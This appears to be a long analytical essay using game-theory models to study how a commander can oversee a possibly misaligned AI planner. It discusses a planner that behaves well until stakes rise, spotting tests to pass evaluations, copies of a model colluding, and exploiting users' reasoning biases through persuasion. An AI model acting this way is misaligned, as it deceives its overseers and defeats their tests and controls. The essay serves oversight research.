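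A strong reputation for competence can also make an adviser less useful. *Experts, Conflicts of Interest, and Reputation for Ability* (Pavesi and Scotti, 2011) models an expert who wants to push the listener's belief in one direction and also wants to look competent. Suppose the planner wants the commander to think the enemy is weak, and the commander considers this 30% likely. A good planner reads the evidence correctly 90% of the time and a bad one 50%, and nobody knows which kind this planner is. The planner puts a weight of 0.2 on the commander's belief that the enemy is weak and 0.8 on her belief that the planner is good.

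If the chance that the planner is good is 50%, falsely reporting that the enemy is weak gains it 0.07 by changing the receiver's belief about the enemy but loses it 0.26 in expected reputation, so it tells the truth. If the chance is 95%, the gain rises to 0.14 because she trusts the report more, and the loss falls to 0.13 because the report changes the planner's reputation less. The planner would then lie, and the only remaining equilibrium in this model is babbling, in which she learns nothing from its reports. She therefore learns more from the first planner, which is right 70% of the time, than from the second, which is right 88% of the time.

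A receiver might therefore want to limit what her adviser knows. Arieli, Geffner and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Optimal Information Design in Sender-Receiver Cheap Talk Interactions*, show that making a fully informed adviser's information less precise can sometimes help both sides. In Ivanov and Sam's *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, the receiver secretly picks at random between two ways of generating the adviser's information. Each reveals the state exactly to someone who knows which is in use. She can then get the full truth from the adviser, however large its bias. But the adviser must start out uninformed and depend on her for its information. An adviser that had its own sources, or could guess which one she picked, might escape this control.

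### What competence is worth without a limit on the bias

The commander needs some limit on how much she can lose, and a bound on the planner's bias is only one way to get it. When she obeys a plan she can't evaluate, or lets the planner carry it out, that bound is her only protection. She gains from the planner's competence if its target is close enough to hers, and otherwise she is better off with her standing plan.

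She can benefit from some of the planner's competence without knowing its goals. If the planner reports a gap in the enemy's radar coverage and a cheap drone flight confirms it, she has learned something true, whatever the planner's reason for reporting it. A more competent planner can find more such gaps, but its goals still affect which ones it reports, and she has to judge for herself what to do about them.

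She can also limit the choices. With only ten roads, as in the earlier example, even a hostile planner could do little harm. Making the planner better at finding the right road can then help her if it is aligned and hurts her little if it isn't. This protection lasts only while she understands every option on the list, and the list would leave out many of the best plans that a far more competent planner could find.

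## What if the adviser can predict how the receiver reasons?

An AI system that has studied years of the commander's orders might foresee how she will react to anything it tells her. The standard models already assume this ability. In equilibrium, the planner chooses each message knowing which share she will commit in response. With a bias of 0.04, the planner knows that its third message leads to a commitment of 0.345, and a better simulation of the commander would produce the same number.

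Better prediction can help the planner only with what an equilibrium omits or leaves uncertain, such as the commander's mistakes, her private information, or any part of her decision that she leaves to chance.

### A prosecutor who understands the judge perfectly

Kamenica and Lin's *Commitment and Randomization in Communication* (2025) illustrates this with a standard example about a prosecutor and a judge. The defendant is guilty with probability 0.3. The judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence, and the prosecutor wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. He knows exactly how she reasons, but this doesn't help him if he can only talk. If some statement led her to convict, he would make it in every case. She would then learn nothing from it and would acquit.

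The prosecutor does better if he can commit in advance to an investigation and to reporting its result. His best investigation always indicates guilt when the defendant is guilty, and does so 3/7 of the time when the defendant is innocent. Half the defendants with a guilty result are then actually guilty, which is just enough for the judge to convict. She convicts 60% of defendants, although only 30% are guilty. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time, the same as if she had acquitted everyone. If the prosecutor could use only investigations that always gave the same result for innocent defendants and the same result for guilty ones, he would choose one that revealed the truth. The conviction rate would fall to 30%, and every verdict would be right.

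Predicting the judge's reasoning matters once the prosecutor can commit to an investigation, because he designs it around the probability of guilt she requires to convict. If she secretly required 55%, the same investigation would produce no convictions.

If the judge takes statements at face value, the prosecutor doesn't need to commit to anything. He says "guilty" every time, she convicts every time, and only 30% of her verdicts are right.

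### Staying one step ahead

Few people are as gullible as that judge, but many reason only a few steps ahead. In level-k models, a level-0 listener believes what she hears, a level-1 speaker exploits that belief, the next listener corrects for the exploitation, and so on. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* (2003) uses this kind of limited reasoning to explain deception in war, starting from the Allies' feint at Calais before the 1944 Normandy landings. His slides, *Outguessing and Deception in Novel Strategic Situations*, give simplified payoffs in which the Germans lose whatever the Allies gain.

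| | Germans defend Calais | Germans defend Normandy |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | −1 | 2 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 1 | −1 |

If both sides reason correctly, the Germans defend Calais 60% of the time, the Allies attack it 40% of the time and gain 0.2 on average, and announcements make no difference. But if the Germans believe announcements, the Allies can gain 2 by announcing Normandy and attacking Calais. If the Germans assume that every announcement is a lie, the Allies can gain the same by announcing Calais and attacking it. If the Allies mistake one kind of German for the other, they lose 1. The Allies therefore need to know how many steps of reasoning the Germans take, and reasoning many steps further doesn't help by itself. In some of the main cases Crawford studies, rational players exploit less rational ones without being fooled themselves.

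The commander's interests conflict less with those of a slightly biased planner. Suppose the planner's bias is 0.04 and it knows that she habitually subtracts 0.12 from every report. When the right share is 0.40, it reports 0.56 and she commits 0.44, which is what it wanted. Her predictable mistake in effect delegates the decision to the planner, and at this bias that is better for her than reasoning correctly. At a bias of 0.4, however, she loses 0.117, compared with 0.083 if she had ignored the planner. As with delegation, whether the planner's foresight hurts her therefore depends on the size of the bias.

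### Not knowing who is credulous

In *Credulity, lies, and costly talk*, Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007) study an adviser who addresses a whole group and knows what proportion of it is credulous. Suppose the planner tells many commanders how many battalions the enemy has. Each commander wants to send the same number as the enemy has, but the planner wants them to send one more on average. If a fifth of the commanders believe whatever the planner reports, it exaggerates by five. When the enemy has 40 battalions, the planner reports 45. The credulous commanders send 45, the others subtract five and send 40, and the average is 41.

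The planner exaggerates by its bias divided by the credulous share, so it misleads each credulous commander more when there are fewer of them. If only 5% are credulous, it exaggerates by 20 battalions. The sophisticated commanders still learn the exact truth, which they could not do if everyone were sophisticated. This result requires a state with no upper limit, because otherwise the planner runs out of higher numbers to report. The planner always gets the average it wants, so it has no reason to reduce its bias. Kartik and colleagues see this as a possible argument for rules that separate analysts from a bank's other business.

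Now suppose that the planner can tell which commanders are credulous, speaks to each one privately and wants each response to be one too high. It tells a credulous commander 41, so her error falls from five battalions to one. It goes back to giving a sophisticated commander vague messages, because she got precise information only when there were credulous listeners too. In this example, better prediction helps credulous commanders but hurts sophisticated ones.

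A lone sophisticated commander can lose in the same way. Kartik and colleagues note that precise communication can work even if she isn't credulous, as long as the adviser thinks she might be. A planner that could tell she wasn't credulous would lose that reason for restraint.

### Persuading with facts the receiver already has

A planner can also mislead the commander by offering an interpretation of evidence they both already have. Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2019), in *Using Models to Persuade*, give the example of an entrepreneur whose first two startups failed and whose next three succeeded. An investor initially considers every success rate equally likely. If one rate applies to all five startups, the sixth has a 57% chance of success. But the entrepreneur can argue that something changed after the second failure, so that only the last three count, and the estimate rises to 80%.

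Schwartzstein and Sunderam assume that people adopt the interpretation that makes the known facts most likely, out of those they have heard. This sequence of results has a probability of 1.7% if the success rate stayed the same and 8.3% if it changed after the second startup. The investor therefore adopts the story that the rate changed, even if it stayed the same and someone has told her so.

The story fits so well partly because the entrepreneur chose it after seeing the results. An investor who had considered all four possible moments of change in advance would be more cautious. If she had given the single rate a probability of one half and divided the rest equally among the four, her estimate would be 70%. But receivers in the basic model cannot think of interpretations themselves, and they don't allow for the persuader's freedom to choose one after seeing the results. A planner that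 can generate thousands of interpretations has far more of this freedom than an entrepreneur.

The planner's influence is limited because an interpretation that makes the facts unsurprising gives the listener little reason to change her mind. For example, nobody can convince a basketball scout that one successful free throw reveals the next LeBron James, because ordinary players make free throws all the time. False interpretations are most persuasive when the true one explains the facts poorly, as happens when results are largely random. More data can make them more persuasive by providing more apparent patterns to explain.

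Competition doesn't necessarily help either. Schwartzstein and Sunderam consider a prosecutor and a defence lawyer who offer rival interpretations of the same evidence. If the evidence is completely open to interpretation, the juror reaches the verdict she would have reached without the evidence, because the side her initial view favours can always offer a reading that confirms that view.

Knowing the individual matters because people start with different beliefs and default interpretations. The published version of the paper, Schwartzstein and Sunderam (2021), concludes that a persuader is more effective with private messages tailored to each receiver than with one message for all. An AI system that talks with each user separately can easily tailor its messages.

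### Mistakes in weighing evidence

A receiver can also understand what a message means but give it the wrong weight. *Non-Bayesian Persuasion* (de Clippel and Zhang, 2020) studies receivers whose final belief is a fixed distortion of the correct one. For example, some people move only part of the way from their old belief to the correct new one, and others give too little weight to how common something was to begin with (base-rate neglect).

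In the courtroom example, suppose the prosecutor can commit to an investigation and knows how the judge updates. The slow judge in the table moves halfway to the correct probability. The judge with base-rate neglect replaces the initial odds of guilt, 3 to 7, with their square root, which brings them closer to even.

| How the judge responds to evidence | Defendants she convicts | Correct verdicts |
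|---|---|---|
| Updates correctly | 60% | 70% |
| Moves only halfway | 43% | 87% |
| Partly neglects the base rate | 76% | 54% |
| Adopts whatever belief the prosecutor suggests | 100% | 30% |
| Never changes her mind | 0% | 70% |

The slow judge does better than the one who updates correctly. The correct probability of guilt has to reach 70% before she believes it is 50%, so the prosecutor has to design a more accurate investigation. Base-rate neglect has the opposite effect, and a judge with this bias would do better to ignore the prosecutor. De Clippel and Zhang point out that a completely gullible receiver is best for the persuader and one who never updates is worst. Between these extremes, they prove that no other rule in a large class is always better or always worse for the persuader than correct updating.

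The slow judge also benefits because the prosecutor knows about her mistake. If he thought she updated correctly, he would choose an investigation that raised the correct probability to only 50%. She would move to 40% and acquit everyone, so only 70% of her verdicts would be right.

In *Learning to Persuade a Biased Receiver*, Pan, Tambe and colleagues (2026) prove that a receiver who moves only part of the way from her prior to the Bayesian posterior is never worse off on average with the adviser's information than without it. But an adviser who knows how far she moves can leave her better or worse off than one who treats her as Bayesian. In their example, a state has a prior probability of 10%, and the receiver takes a moderate action once she considers that state at least 20% likely. If she moves a fifth of the way, an adviser who treats her as Bayesian sends evidence too weak to change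 her action, and she gains nothing. An adviser who knows how far she moves sends stronger evidence, and she gains 0.33. If she moves a third of the way, the first adviser's evidence is stronger than necessary, and she gains 0.30. The second adviser weakens the evidence until she is only just willing to act, and she gains 0.25.

An adviser can learn the size of this mistake by watching what the receiver does. In the simplest case, it starts with evidence strong enough to persuade her however slowly she updates, then weakens it in small steps. The adviser loses little when the evidence is slightly too strong, but fails to persuade her when it is too weak. Pan and colleagues' method exploits this difference, so the total loss from learning over T decisions grows only in proportion to log log T, which rises from about 2.6 for a million decisions to 3.3 for a trillion. Their adviser knows the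 receiver's preferences, and in the main model her starting beliefs too, so it has only one number to learn.

An adviser can also exploit a receiver's reasoning mistakes by releasing information in stages. This never helps the adviser if the receiver is Bayesian, but Azrieli and Das (2025), in *Sequential Non-Bayesian Persuasion*, show that it does help with many kinds of non-Bayesian receiver. The commander might therefore ask for all the relevant evidence at once, although this wouldn't correct mistakes in how she weighs it.

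### Predicting what the receiver privately knows

In the standard models, all the receiver's information about the state comes from the adviser. If the receiver also has a private hint, the adviser may know how reliable it is but not its content. Arieli, Gradwohl and Smorodinsky (2023) find in *Informationally Robust Cheap-Talk* that even an extremely weak hint can destroy some equilibria.

One of their examples fits the earlier choice between plan A, plan B and holding back, with different numbers. The commander now adopts a plan once she is 60% sure of it, and the planner gets 3 if she chooses A, 4 if she chooses B and 1 if she holds back. In the planner's best equilibrium without hints, it gets 3 on average from each recommendation. A weak private hint changes little because the planner needs to be indifferent only when A is right. This kind of equilibrium survived slight variations in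 the planner's preferences for the same reason.

Now add a fourth option, which she prefers when she is at least 80% sure that A is right, and which gives the planner 0. A recommendation of A must now not convince her too strongly, so the planner has to be indifferent between recommending A and B whichever plan is right. This is impossible at a payoff of 3, because her hint points to the right plan more often than the wrong one, which makes a recommendation of B worth more to the planner when B is right. The planner can therefore no longer get 3, however weak the hint is, although equilibria with a lower payoff still exist.

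Arieli and colleagues assume that the adviser doesn't see the receiver's hint. If the planner could predict a weak hint exactly, and the receiver knew that it could, the two would again have the same odds in mind. The planner could then adjust its messages to those odds, which would restore an equilibrium that the receiver's private information had destroyed and bring the planner's payoff back to 3.

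The prosecutor also gains from knowing what the judge knows. Suppose she has private evidence that leaves her either 45% or 15% sure of guilt, with equal probability. If he knows which, he can tailor the investigation to her belief and still wins 60% of cases on average. If he doesn't, his best option is to design the investigation for the 45% belief, and he wins 45% of cases. Her verdicts are right 70% of the time whether or not he knows her belief, so half of the extra convictions are of innocent people.

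Private information protects a receiver more clearly when the adviser may be hostile. In Dworczak and Smolin's example, a doctor keeps her interview notes from the AI system so that it can't tailor its lies to them. If the system can work out from the patient's records what the notes say, withholding them no longer helps.

### Knowing the rule and foreseeing the dice

A max-min rule keeps its guarantee even if a hostile planner knows the rule. The limit on the commander's expected loss already assumes that a misaligned planner chooses the most harmful reply to her trust region, so she could publish the region without raising that limit.

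Some protective rules rely on chance, and these can fail if the opponent knows the outcome as well as the odds. In the Calais game, the Germans get their best guarantee by randomly defending Calais 60% of the time and Normandy the rest. They then lose 0.2 on average, even if the Allies know the percentages. But if the Allies can foresee each draw, they always attack the undefended place. The Germans then lose 1 when they defend Calais and 2 when they defend Normandy, or 1.4 on average. They would do better to defend Calais every time and lose only 1.

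The commander's trust region involves no random choice, so this kind of foresight doesn't weaken it, but it can weaken safeguards that rely on chance. If she verifies one of the planner's ten claims at random, a planner that foresees which one she will check can safely lie about the other nine. Ivanov and Sam's receiver, who secretly picks how to generate the adviser's information, also depends on chance. People who try to choose at random tend to follow patterns, and anyone who knows a computer's program and its starting value can predict its pseudorandom numbers. The commander can avoid both problems by drawing a random number from a physical source after the planner has given its advice.

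Being predictable can also be an advantage. In *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players*, Kovařík, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2023) analyse games in which one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate another and learn what it will do. If the only obstacle to cooperation is that the first player can't trust the second, simulation can lead to outcomes that are better for both. In other games it leaves both worse off. Their main motivation is that people may be able to simulate AI systems, for example by running copies of them.

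The same reasoning applies when the planner simulates the commander. If she reliably follows recommendations, the planner can foresee this and has no reason to exaggerate further. If the planner's bias is small and known, her predictability then replaces the binding promise she could not otherwise make, but only if she really would follow the report. Her predictability also exposes her to the full bias if it is larger than she thinks.

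### How well can language models persuade and predict people?

Experiments suggest that language models can persuade people effectively, but the evidence that this depends on knowing about the individual is mixed. In *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi and colleagues (2025) had 900 people debate either another person or GPT-4, a model from 2023. Some opponents received basic personal details about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. When GPT-4 had these details, the odds that people moved towards its position were 81% higher than with a human opponent who lacked them. Without the details, its persuasiveness did not differ significantly from that of human opponents.

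A much larger study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg et al., 2025), tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Personalization changed attitudes by less than one percentage point. Training a model to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and changing the prompting strategy increased it by up to 27%. The most persuasive models made many factual claims, and the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate.

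These studies measured changes of opinion, which may have been improvements. *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders* (Schoenegger et al., 2025) used quiz questions with known answers. Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised people's accuracy by about 12 percentage points when it argued for correct answers and lowered it by about 15 when it argued for wrong ones. Human persuaders, who earned money for succeeding, raised or lowered accuracy by about 8 points. Quiz takers also earned money for correct answers, so they had a reason to be careful.

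Models can also predict choices directly. Binz and colleagues (2025), in *A Foundation Model to Predict and Capture Human Cognition*, trained a model called Centaur on more than 10 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. For people outside its training data, Centaur gave their actual choices a typical probability of about 64%, compared with 57% for established psychological models. *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026) applies de Clippel and Zhang's theory to simulate people in games like the prosecutor's.

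The 2025 persuasion studies used models that are now several generations old, so current systems may well do better. Centaur, at 64% accuracy, was far from predicting every choice. But an adviser that speaks to millions of people doesn't need to predict each person's choice. Like Kartik and colleagues' planner, it can benefit from knowing only how common a mistake is.

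## Can track records, tests or second opinions make up for not knowing the objective?

Most of the results so far assume the commander knows something about the planner's goal, such as its exact bias, the probability of each possible bias, or at least the alignment probability α. If she doubted a human adviser's motives, she would look at past advice, set a test or ask someone else. These methods can also inform her about an AI planner, but how much she learns depends on what a misaligned planner would have done in the same situation.

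### A good record from a planner that can wait

Suppose the planner made a hundred recommendations in peacetime, all of them good, and a war now begins. Before seeing this record, the commander thought the planner 90% likely to be aligned, which is odds of 9 to 1. Bayes' rule multiplies those odds by

(chance of this record from an aligned planner) / (chance of this record from a misaligned planner).

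If an aligned planner was certain to give good advice, only the lower number matters.

| What misaligned planners do in peacetime | Chance of a perfect record | Probability of alignment after seeing it |
|---|---|---|
| All give bad advice 5% of the time | 0.6% | 99.9% |
| One in ten behaves perfectly until the war, the rest as above | 10.5% | 98.8% |
| All behave perfectly until the war | 100% | 90% |

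In the last row, the commander has learned nothing about the planner's goals, and extending the record from a hundred good recommendations to a thousand would not help. In the middle row, no record, however long, could raise her confidence above 98.9%. She does learn that the planner is competent, but her doubts were about its goals.

A misaligned planner would have a reason to give honest advice until the stakes are high. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies an agent who must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain. An enemy gains by acting like a friend at first, because being believed is worth more later. It tells the truth while little is at stake, then uses the reputation this earns to lie when a lot is.

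For example, suppose a skirmish is worth 1 and the war that follows is worth 10. The commander gains the stake if she follows good advice, loses it if she follows bad advice, and gets nothing if she ignores the planner. A hostile planner that betrays her in the skirmish gains 1, and she never listens to it again. If it helps her in the skirmish, it loses 1 but then gains 10 by betraying her in the war. With α at 0.9, every hostile planner therefore helps in the skirmish, so the good record leaves α at 0.9. She then follows the planner's advice in the war because the odds still favour it.

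If α starts at 0.4, she would not follow an untested planner into the war, so hostile planners can't all wait until then to betray her. In equilibrium, a third of them betray her in the skirmish. Good advice in the skirmish therefore raises α from 0.4 to 0.5. She learns something from the record, but only enough to make her indifferent about following the planner into the war, and she follows a fifth of the time.

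She might raise the stakes gradually instead. A hostile planner will wait one more round only if the next stake is more than twice the current one, because by helping her it loses the current stake and also gives up the chance to take that stake from her. If she raises the stakes by half each time, a hostile planner does best to betray her at once, when she has little to lose. *Starting small to communicate* (Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay, 2020) also finds that stakes rise over time when the potential conflict is large, although in its model only the receiver knows how large the conflict is.

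The factor of two comes from assuming that good advice hurts the planner. The planner that wants as many vehicles moving as possible loses nothing by planning peacetime exercises well, since exercises keep vehicles moving, so any increase in the stakes is enough to make it wait. It may not be waiting deliberately, because its goal and the commander's don't conflict until the fighting starts. To learn about its goal from its record, the commander needs to find past decisions in which a misaligned planner would have had to give something up to advise her well, and to recognize those decisions she has to know roughly what such a planner might want.

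### When honest planners also make mistakes

In the skirmish, one betrayal exposed the planner. But if honest planners are sometimes wrong, a bad recommendation could be an honest mistake. In *Using Privileged Information To Manipulate Markets*, Benabou and Laroque extend Sobel's model to this case and find that an opportunist with noisy inside information can manipulate prices repeatedly without ever being fully found out.

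Suppose an honest planner's forecasts are right 90% of the time. An opportunist with the same information lies about one forecast in eight, so it is right 80% of the time. A wrong forecast halves the odds that the planner is honest, and a right one raises them by an eighth, so six right forecasts make up for a wrong one. If an opportunist kept lying at this rate, its reputation (the estimated probability that it is honest) would typically fall from 90% to about 10% over a hundred forecasts. But it could stop lying whenever its reputation ran low and start again later.

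Benabou and Laroque suggest that restrictions on insiders' trading may be needed when honesty is hard to verify. The restrictions remove the reason to lie, and they work because everybody knows that insiders lie to make money on trades. The commander would have to know what the planner gains from lying before she could remove that gain.

Concern for reputation can also spoil an aligned planner's advice. Stephen Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001) shows that advisers may hold back an honest opinion because people with bad motives express the same one. Suppose misaligned planners always favour attacking, and α is 0.9. Today the enemy is weak, and an attack would gain the commander 1. Tomorrow she faces a much larger decision, and will follow advice to attack only if she is at least 95% sure that the planner is aligned. Following an aligned planner tomorrow would gain her 5 on average.

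If an aligned planner truthfully recommends attacking today, she can't tell it from a misaligned one, so she ignores it tomorrow. If it falsely recommends holding, she concludes that it must be aligned. The 5 she gains tomorrow outweighs the 1 she loses today, so the aligned planner lies for her benefit. But a misaligned planner that cares about tomorrow can also recommend holding, and once both do so, she learns nothing from either. In Morris's model, the adviser's first report conveys no information if the future matters enough.

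A commander who checks a planner's record for signs of misalignment changes the advice she gets. If she distrusts planners that recommend attacks, even a well-meaning planner has a reason not to report a good opportunity to attack. This problem is smaller if she judges recommendations only by their results, but then she has to find out whether they were right.

### Tests that look like the real thing

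A test has the same weakness as a peacetime record if the planner knows it is being tested. *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* (Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen, 2024) examines what changes when the tester can hide the test. An AI system can be copied or reset to an earlier state, so it may not remember earlier tests. If the tests also look exactly like the real task, the system has to choose without knowing whether it is being tested.

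In this model, an AI planner takes either a good or a bad action. In the real task, the commander gains G from a good action and loses 1 from a bad one. A misaligned planner gains R from a bad action in that task and loses 1 from a good one. It gains and loses nothing from tests or from being rejected. An aligned planner always takes the good action.

Say the commander runs N tests and deploys the planner only if it passes them all. A misaligned planner would like to behave well N times and then badly once, but it can't count. It can only choose a probability p of taking the good action, which applies on every occasion. If p is 1, it passes and then has to serve her faithfully, which it dislikes. If p is 0, it never gets deployed. Its expected payoff is

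pᴺ · [R − (R + 1)p],

which is largest at p = N/(N + 1) · R/(R + 1). The chance that it passes all the tests is pᴺ.

| Number of tests | Good behaviour per test, R = 1 | Passes them all | Good behaviour per test, R = 9 | Passes them all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 25% | 45% | 45% |
| 5 | 42% | 1.3% | 75% | 24% |
| 10 | 45% | 0.04% | 82% | 13% |
| 50 | 49% | almost never | 88% | 0.2% |

More tests make the planner behave better in each one, because each occasion is more likely to be a test. But they also give it more chances to fail, and Chen and colleagues prove that this second effect always outweighs the first. The commander doesn't need to know R exactly, though a planner with more to gain is harder to catch. At R = 99, she would need about 500 tests to cut the pass rate to 0.2%.

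A misaligned planner that passes the tests also behaves better in the real task than it otherwise would, because it can't tell that the real task has arrived. If R is large enough relative to 1/G, she can make use of this. With R = 9 and G = 1, she could run a great many tests and deploy any planner that behaves well in at least a set share of them, slightly below 90%. A misaligned planner would then behave well just often enough to pass, with the same probability in the real task as in the tests, and employing it would be worth about 0.8 to her. This works only if she commits to the cut-off. Otherwise she would deploy any planner she expected to behave this well, whatever its score, and it would have no reason to behave well.

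It matters that the planner can't remember earlier tests. Suppose she let it remember them and kept only the number of tests secret, for instance by drawing at random which of a hundred occasions will be the real one. A misaligned planner then does best to misbehave on the first occasion, and she catches it 99 times out of 100. But one time in a hundred the first occasion is the real one, and she is supposed to deploy a planner she hasn't tested. If she thinks it is probably misaligned, she won't want to. Chen and colleagues prove that without commitment, tests of this kind leave her no better off than deciding on her initial odds. With imperfect recall, she can screen out nearly all misaligned planners without commitment.

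### What if the planner can often spot a test?

In recent evaluations, leading language models could often, but not always, distinguish tests from real use. Chen and colleagues show that screening still works in the limit if every clue the AI might encounter in the real task also appears in tests with at least some minimum probability.

More tests are needed if the planner can recognise some of them. Suppose it recognises nine tests out of ten and behaves perfectly in those, while the tenth looks exactly like the real task. Only the convincing tests can then catch a misaligned planner. With R = 1, ten tests let 35% of misaligned planners through, compared with 0.04% when all ten are convincing. A hundred tests reduce the 35% to about 0.2%. However, if some feature appears only in real tasks, such as live casualty reports that nobody can fake, the planner can behave well until it sees that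 feature, and no number of tests will help.

Chen and colleagues list three conditions for a suitable task. The commander must be able to simulate it, its outcome must matter to the planner only when it is real, and she must be able to judge in the test whether the planner did well. The last condition rules out plans she can't evaluate, and those are the plans for which she most needs a far more competent planner. A large war is also hard to simulate. She can simulate a convincing request for a supply route many times, but passing those tests shows only that the planner doesn't want to misuse supply routes.

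Testing still assumes something about the planner's objective, namely that the planner wants something it can get by misbehaving in the tested task, and wants it enough to risk losing the job. If it can tolerate routine good behaviour because it expects a better opportunity later, it will pass every routine test and behave well in routine work. In the model, a misaligned planner that prefers taking the good action to being rejected is the best case because it always behaves well, but this is reassuring only if the planner will get no further tasks after the one in the model.

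### Two advisers who lean in different directions

The commander might consult a second planner. As mentioned at the start, Battaglini's *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk* (2002) shows that two biased advisers can reveal everything when there is more than one quantity to decide. This generally holds however large the conflicts of interest are.

Suppose she has to choose a share for the north and a share for the south, ignoring the limits at 0 and 1. Planner A wants each share to be four points too high. Planner B wants the right total, but with four points moved from the south to the north. A is therefore unbiased about the difference between the shares and B about their sum, so she asks each planner only for that number and works out both shares from the answers. If A overstated the difference, the north would get more and the south would get less by the same amount. A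 would gain in one sector but lose more in the other, so it tells the truth. This would hold even if its bias were 40 points in each sector.

Battaglini (1999), an earlier version with the same title, notes that the method works even if the advisers don't know each other's preferences, and that the equilibrium still holds if there is a small chance that an adviser has misread the state. The two biases can point in any directions that aren't along the same line, but the commander has to know both directions because she uses them to decide what to ask each planner.

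If A wants five extra points in the north and three in the south, it will misreport the difference, and each share will be off by one point. If it wants 50 and 30, each share will be off by ten. Once she suspects this, she will correct for it, and the cycle of exaggeration and discounting will begin again. The method also relies on each planner wanting the right answer to its question. A planner that only counts moving vehicles doesn't care about the difference, so it has no reason to report it correctly.

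Meyer, Moreno de Barreda and Nafziger (2019), in *Robustness of full revelation in multisender cheap talk*, ask how little the receiver needs to know about the senders' biases. Their receiver knows only that each bias lies within a cone (a range of directions) and may be of any size. They also allow for limits on the available options.

Their solution is easiest to see if both planners want too much in both sectors, by unknown amounts. The commander asks each planner for the right share in each sector and uses the lower of the two reports for each. If one planner reports the truth, the other can't raise either share by exaggerating. It can only lower them by understating, which it doesn't want. Both therefore tell the truth, and the commander only needs to know that neither ever wants less than the right share. Small errors in the reports also cause only small errors in her decision. Meyer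 and colleagues call this the min rule and extend it to other cones by measuring the reports along the most extreme possible directions of bias.

The min rule works only if she can carry out the lower figures. Suppose her orders are to commit shares that add up to at least 1. If one planner reports 0.4 for the north and 0.6 for the south, and the other reports the reverse, the rule would give 0.4 to each region for a total of 0.8, which breaks her orders. No permitted choice is unwelcome to both planners, so full revelation fails. Meyer and colleagues prove that whether full revelation is possible depends on checks of this kind at the edge of the set of permitted options.

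A second opinion also can't guarantee full revelation if the commander doesn't know the direction of one planner's bias. Suppose planner A's bias could point any way. When the reports conflict, the commander can't tell who lied. To be sure that A can't gain by lying when B is truthful, she has to adopt B's report every time they disagree. But then B can get whatever it asks for, and if it has any bias of its own it will use that power. This result concerns full revelation, so she might still learn something from the two of them, but she can't rely on a second planner she knows nothing about to make the first one honest.

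### Competition among misaligned planners

Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, assume that some weighted average of the advisers' goals is close to the user's, rather than that the user knows each adviser's goal. No single adviser has to be aligned. In their example, a doctor consults several medical AI systems, each of which aims to make patients well but also favours its sponsor's drugs. Each drug has only one maker, so if every maker sponsors a system, the favouritism cancels out and the average of the systems' goals matches the doctor's.

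One illustration of the effect of competition uses a prosecutor and a defence lawyer, and the same payoffs fit a commander who must choose whether to attack or hold. The enemy is weak with probability 2/3.

| | Commander | Planner A | Planner B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack a weak enemy | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Attack a strong enemy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Hold against a weak enemy | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hold against a strong enemy | 2 | 0 | 2 |

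Planner A always prefers an attack and B always prefers holding, but their payoffs add up to hers. With no advice, she attacks and gets 1.67 on average. A alone would tell her nothing, since she would attack anyway. B alone would say "strong" whenever the enemy is strong and half the time when it is weak, which is just enough to make her hold. That also leaves her with 1.67. If each planner ignores the other, she can consult both and still get 1.67.

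This isn't stable once the planners take each other into account. If she always attacks, B gets nothing but would get 0.67 by revealing the truth. If she holds whenever B says "strong", A gets 0.67 but could get 1.33 by revealing the truth. Whenever she is missing information, the planners' combined payoff is lower than it could be, so at least one of them would gain by supplying it. She therefore gets the full 2 in equilibrium.

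The general proof has the same structure. Collina and colleagues measure payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1 and let ε be the largest gap, over all actions and states, between the user's payoff and the weighted average of the planners' payoffs. If an aligned AI could have led the user to her best action, then in every equilibrium her payoff is within 2ε of what she would have got with that AI. She doesn't have to know the weights, only that some set of weights works.

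This is a much weaker requirement than knowing each goal, but the theorem also assumes a good deal else. The AI systems, or the companies that build them, must commit to a way of answering before the conversation starts. The user must know how each system answers, draw the correct conclusions and act on them. Collina and colleagues argue that fixed model weights make the commitment realistic, but concede that ordinary cheap talk may better describe systems that change over time. In another version of the result, the user evaluates every system and then deals only with the best one. This version needs fewer assumptions about what an aligned AI could communicate, but it relies on the evaluation showing how each system will behave afterwards, which is the same problem that tests have.

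Competition of this kind also needs a different mix of planners from the min rule. Meyer and colleagues need all possible biases to lean the same way, so that one response can be unwelcome to both planners. Collina and colleagues need the misaligned parts of the goals to point in different directions and cancel out. A commander who knows nothing about the planners' goals can't tell which mix she has, if either.

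### Why ten copies are not ten opinions

Competition between copies of one model doesn't help, because the average of identical goals is the same goal. If the commander consults two copies of planner A, neither has any reason to reveal that the enemy is strong, and she still gets 1.67.

The min rule looks more promising because it works well for planners that lean the same way, but it assumes that each planner takes the other's honesty as given. Two copies of the same program that both want four extra points and get the same question are likely to reason the same way, without communicating, and both report 0.44 when the right share is 0.40. The lower report is then 0.44. Meyer and colleagues mention collusion as a separate problem, and it is hard to rule out between two such copies.

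Copies also tend to share their errors about the facts. In Battaggion and Karakoç (2022), *On the bright side of correlation information transmission*, two experts each get a rough signal, high or low, about a number between 0 and 1. One high signal gives a best estimate of 0.67. If two experts with independent sources both honestly report a high signal, the estimate rises to 0.75. If there is a 50% chance that they drew on the same source, it rises only to 0.70, and if they certainly did, it stays at 0.67. Battaggion and Karakoç also find that shared sources generally make it harder to get the experts to tell the truth. When the biases are uncertain enough, however, a high correlation can sometimes help the decision maker by disciplining the more biased expert.

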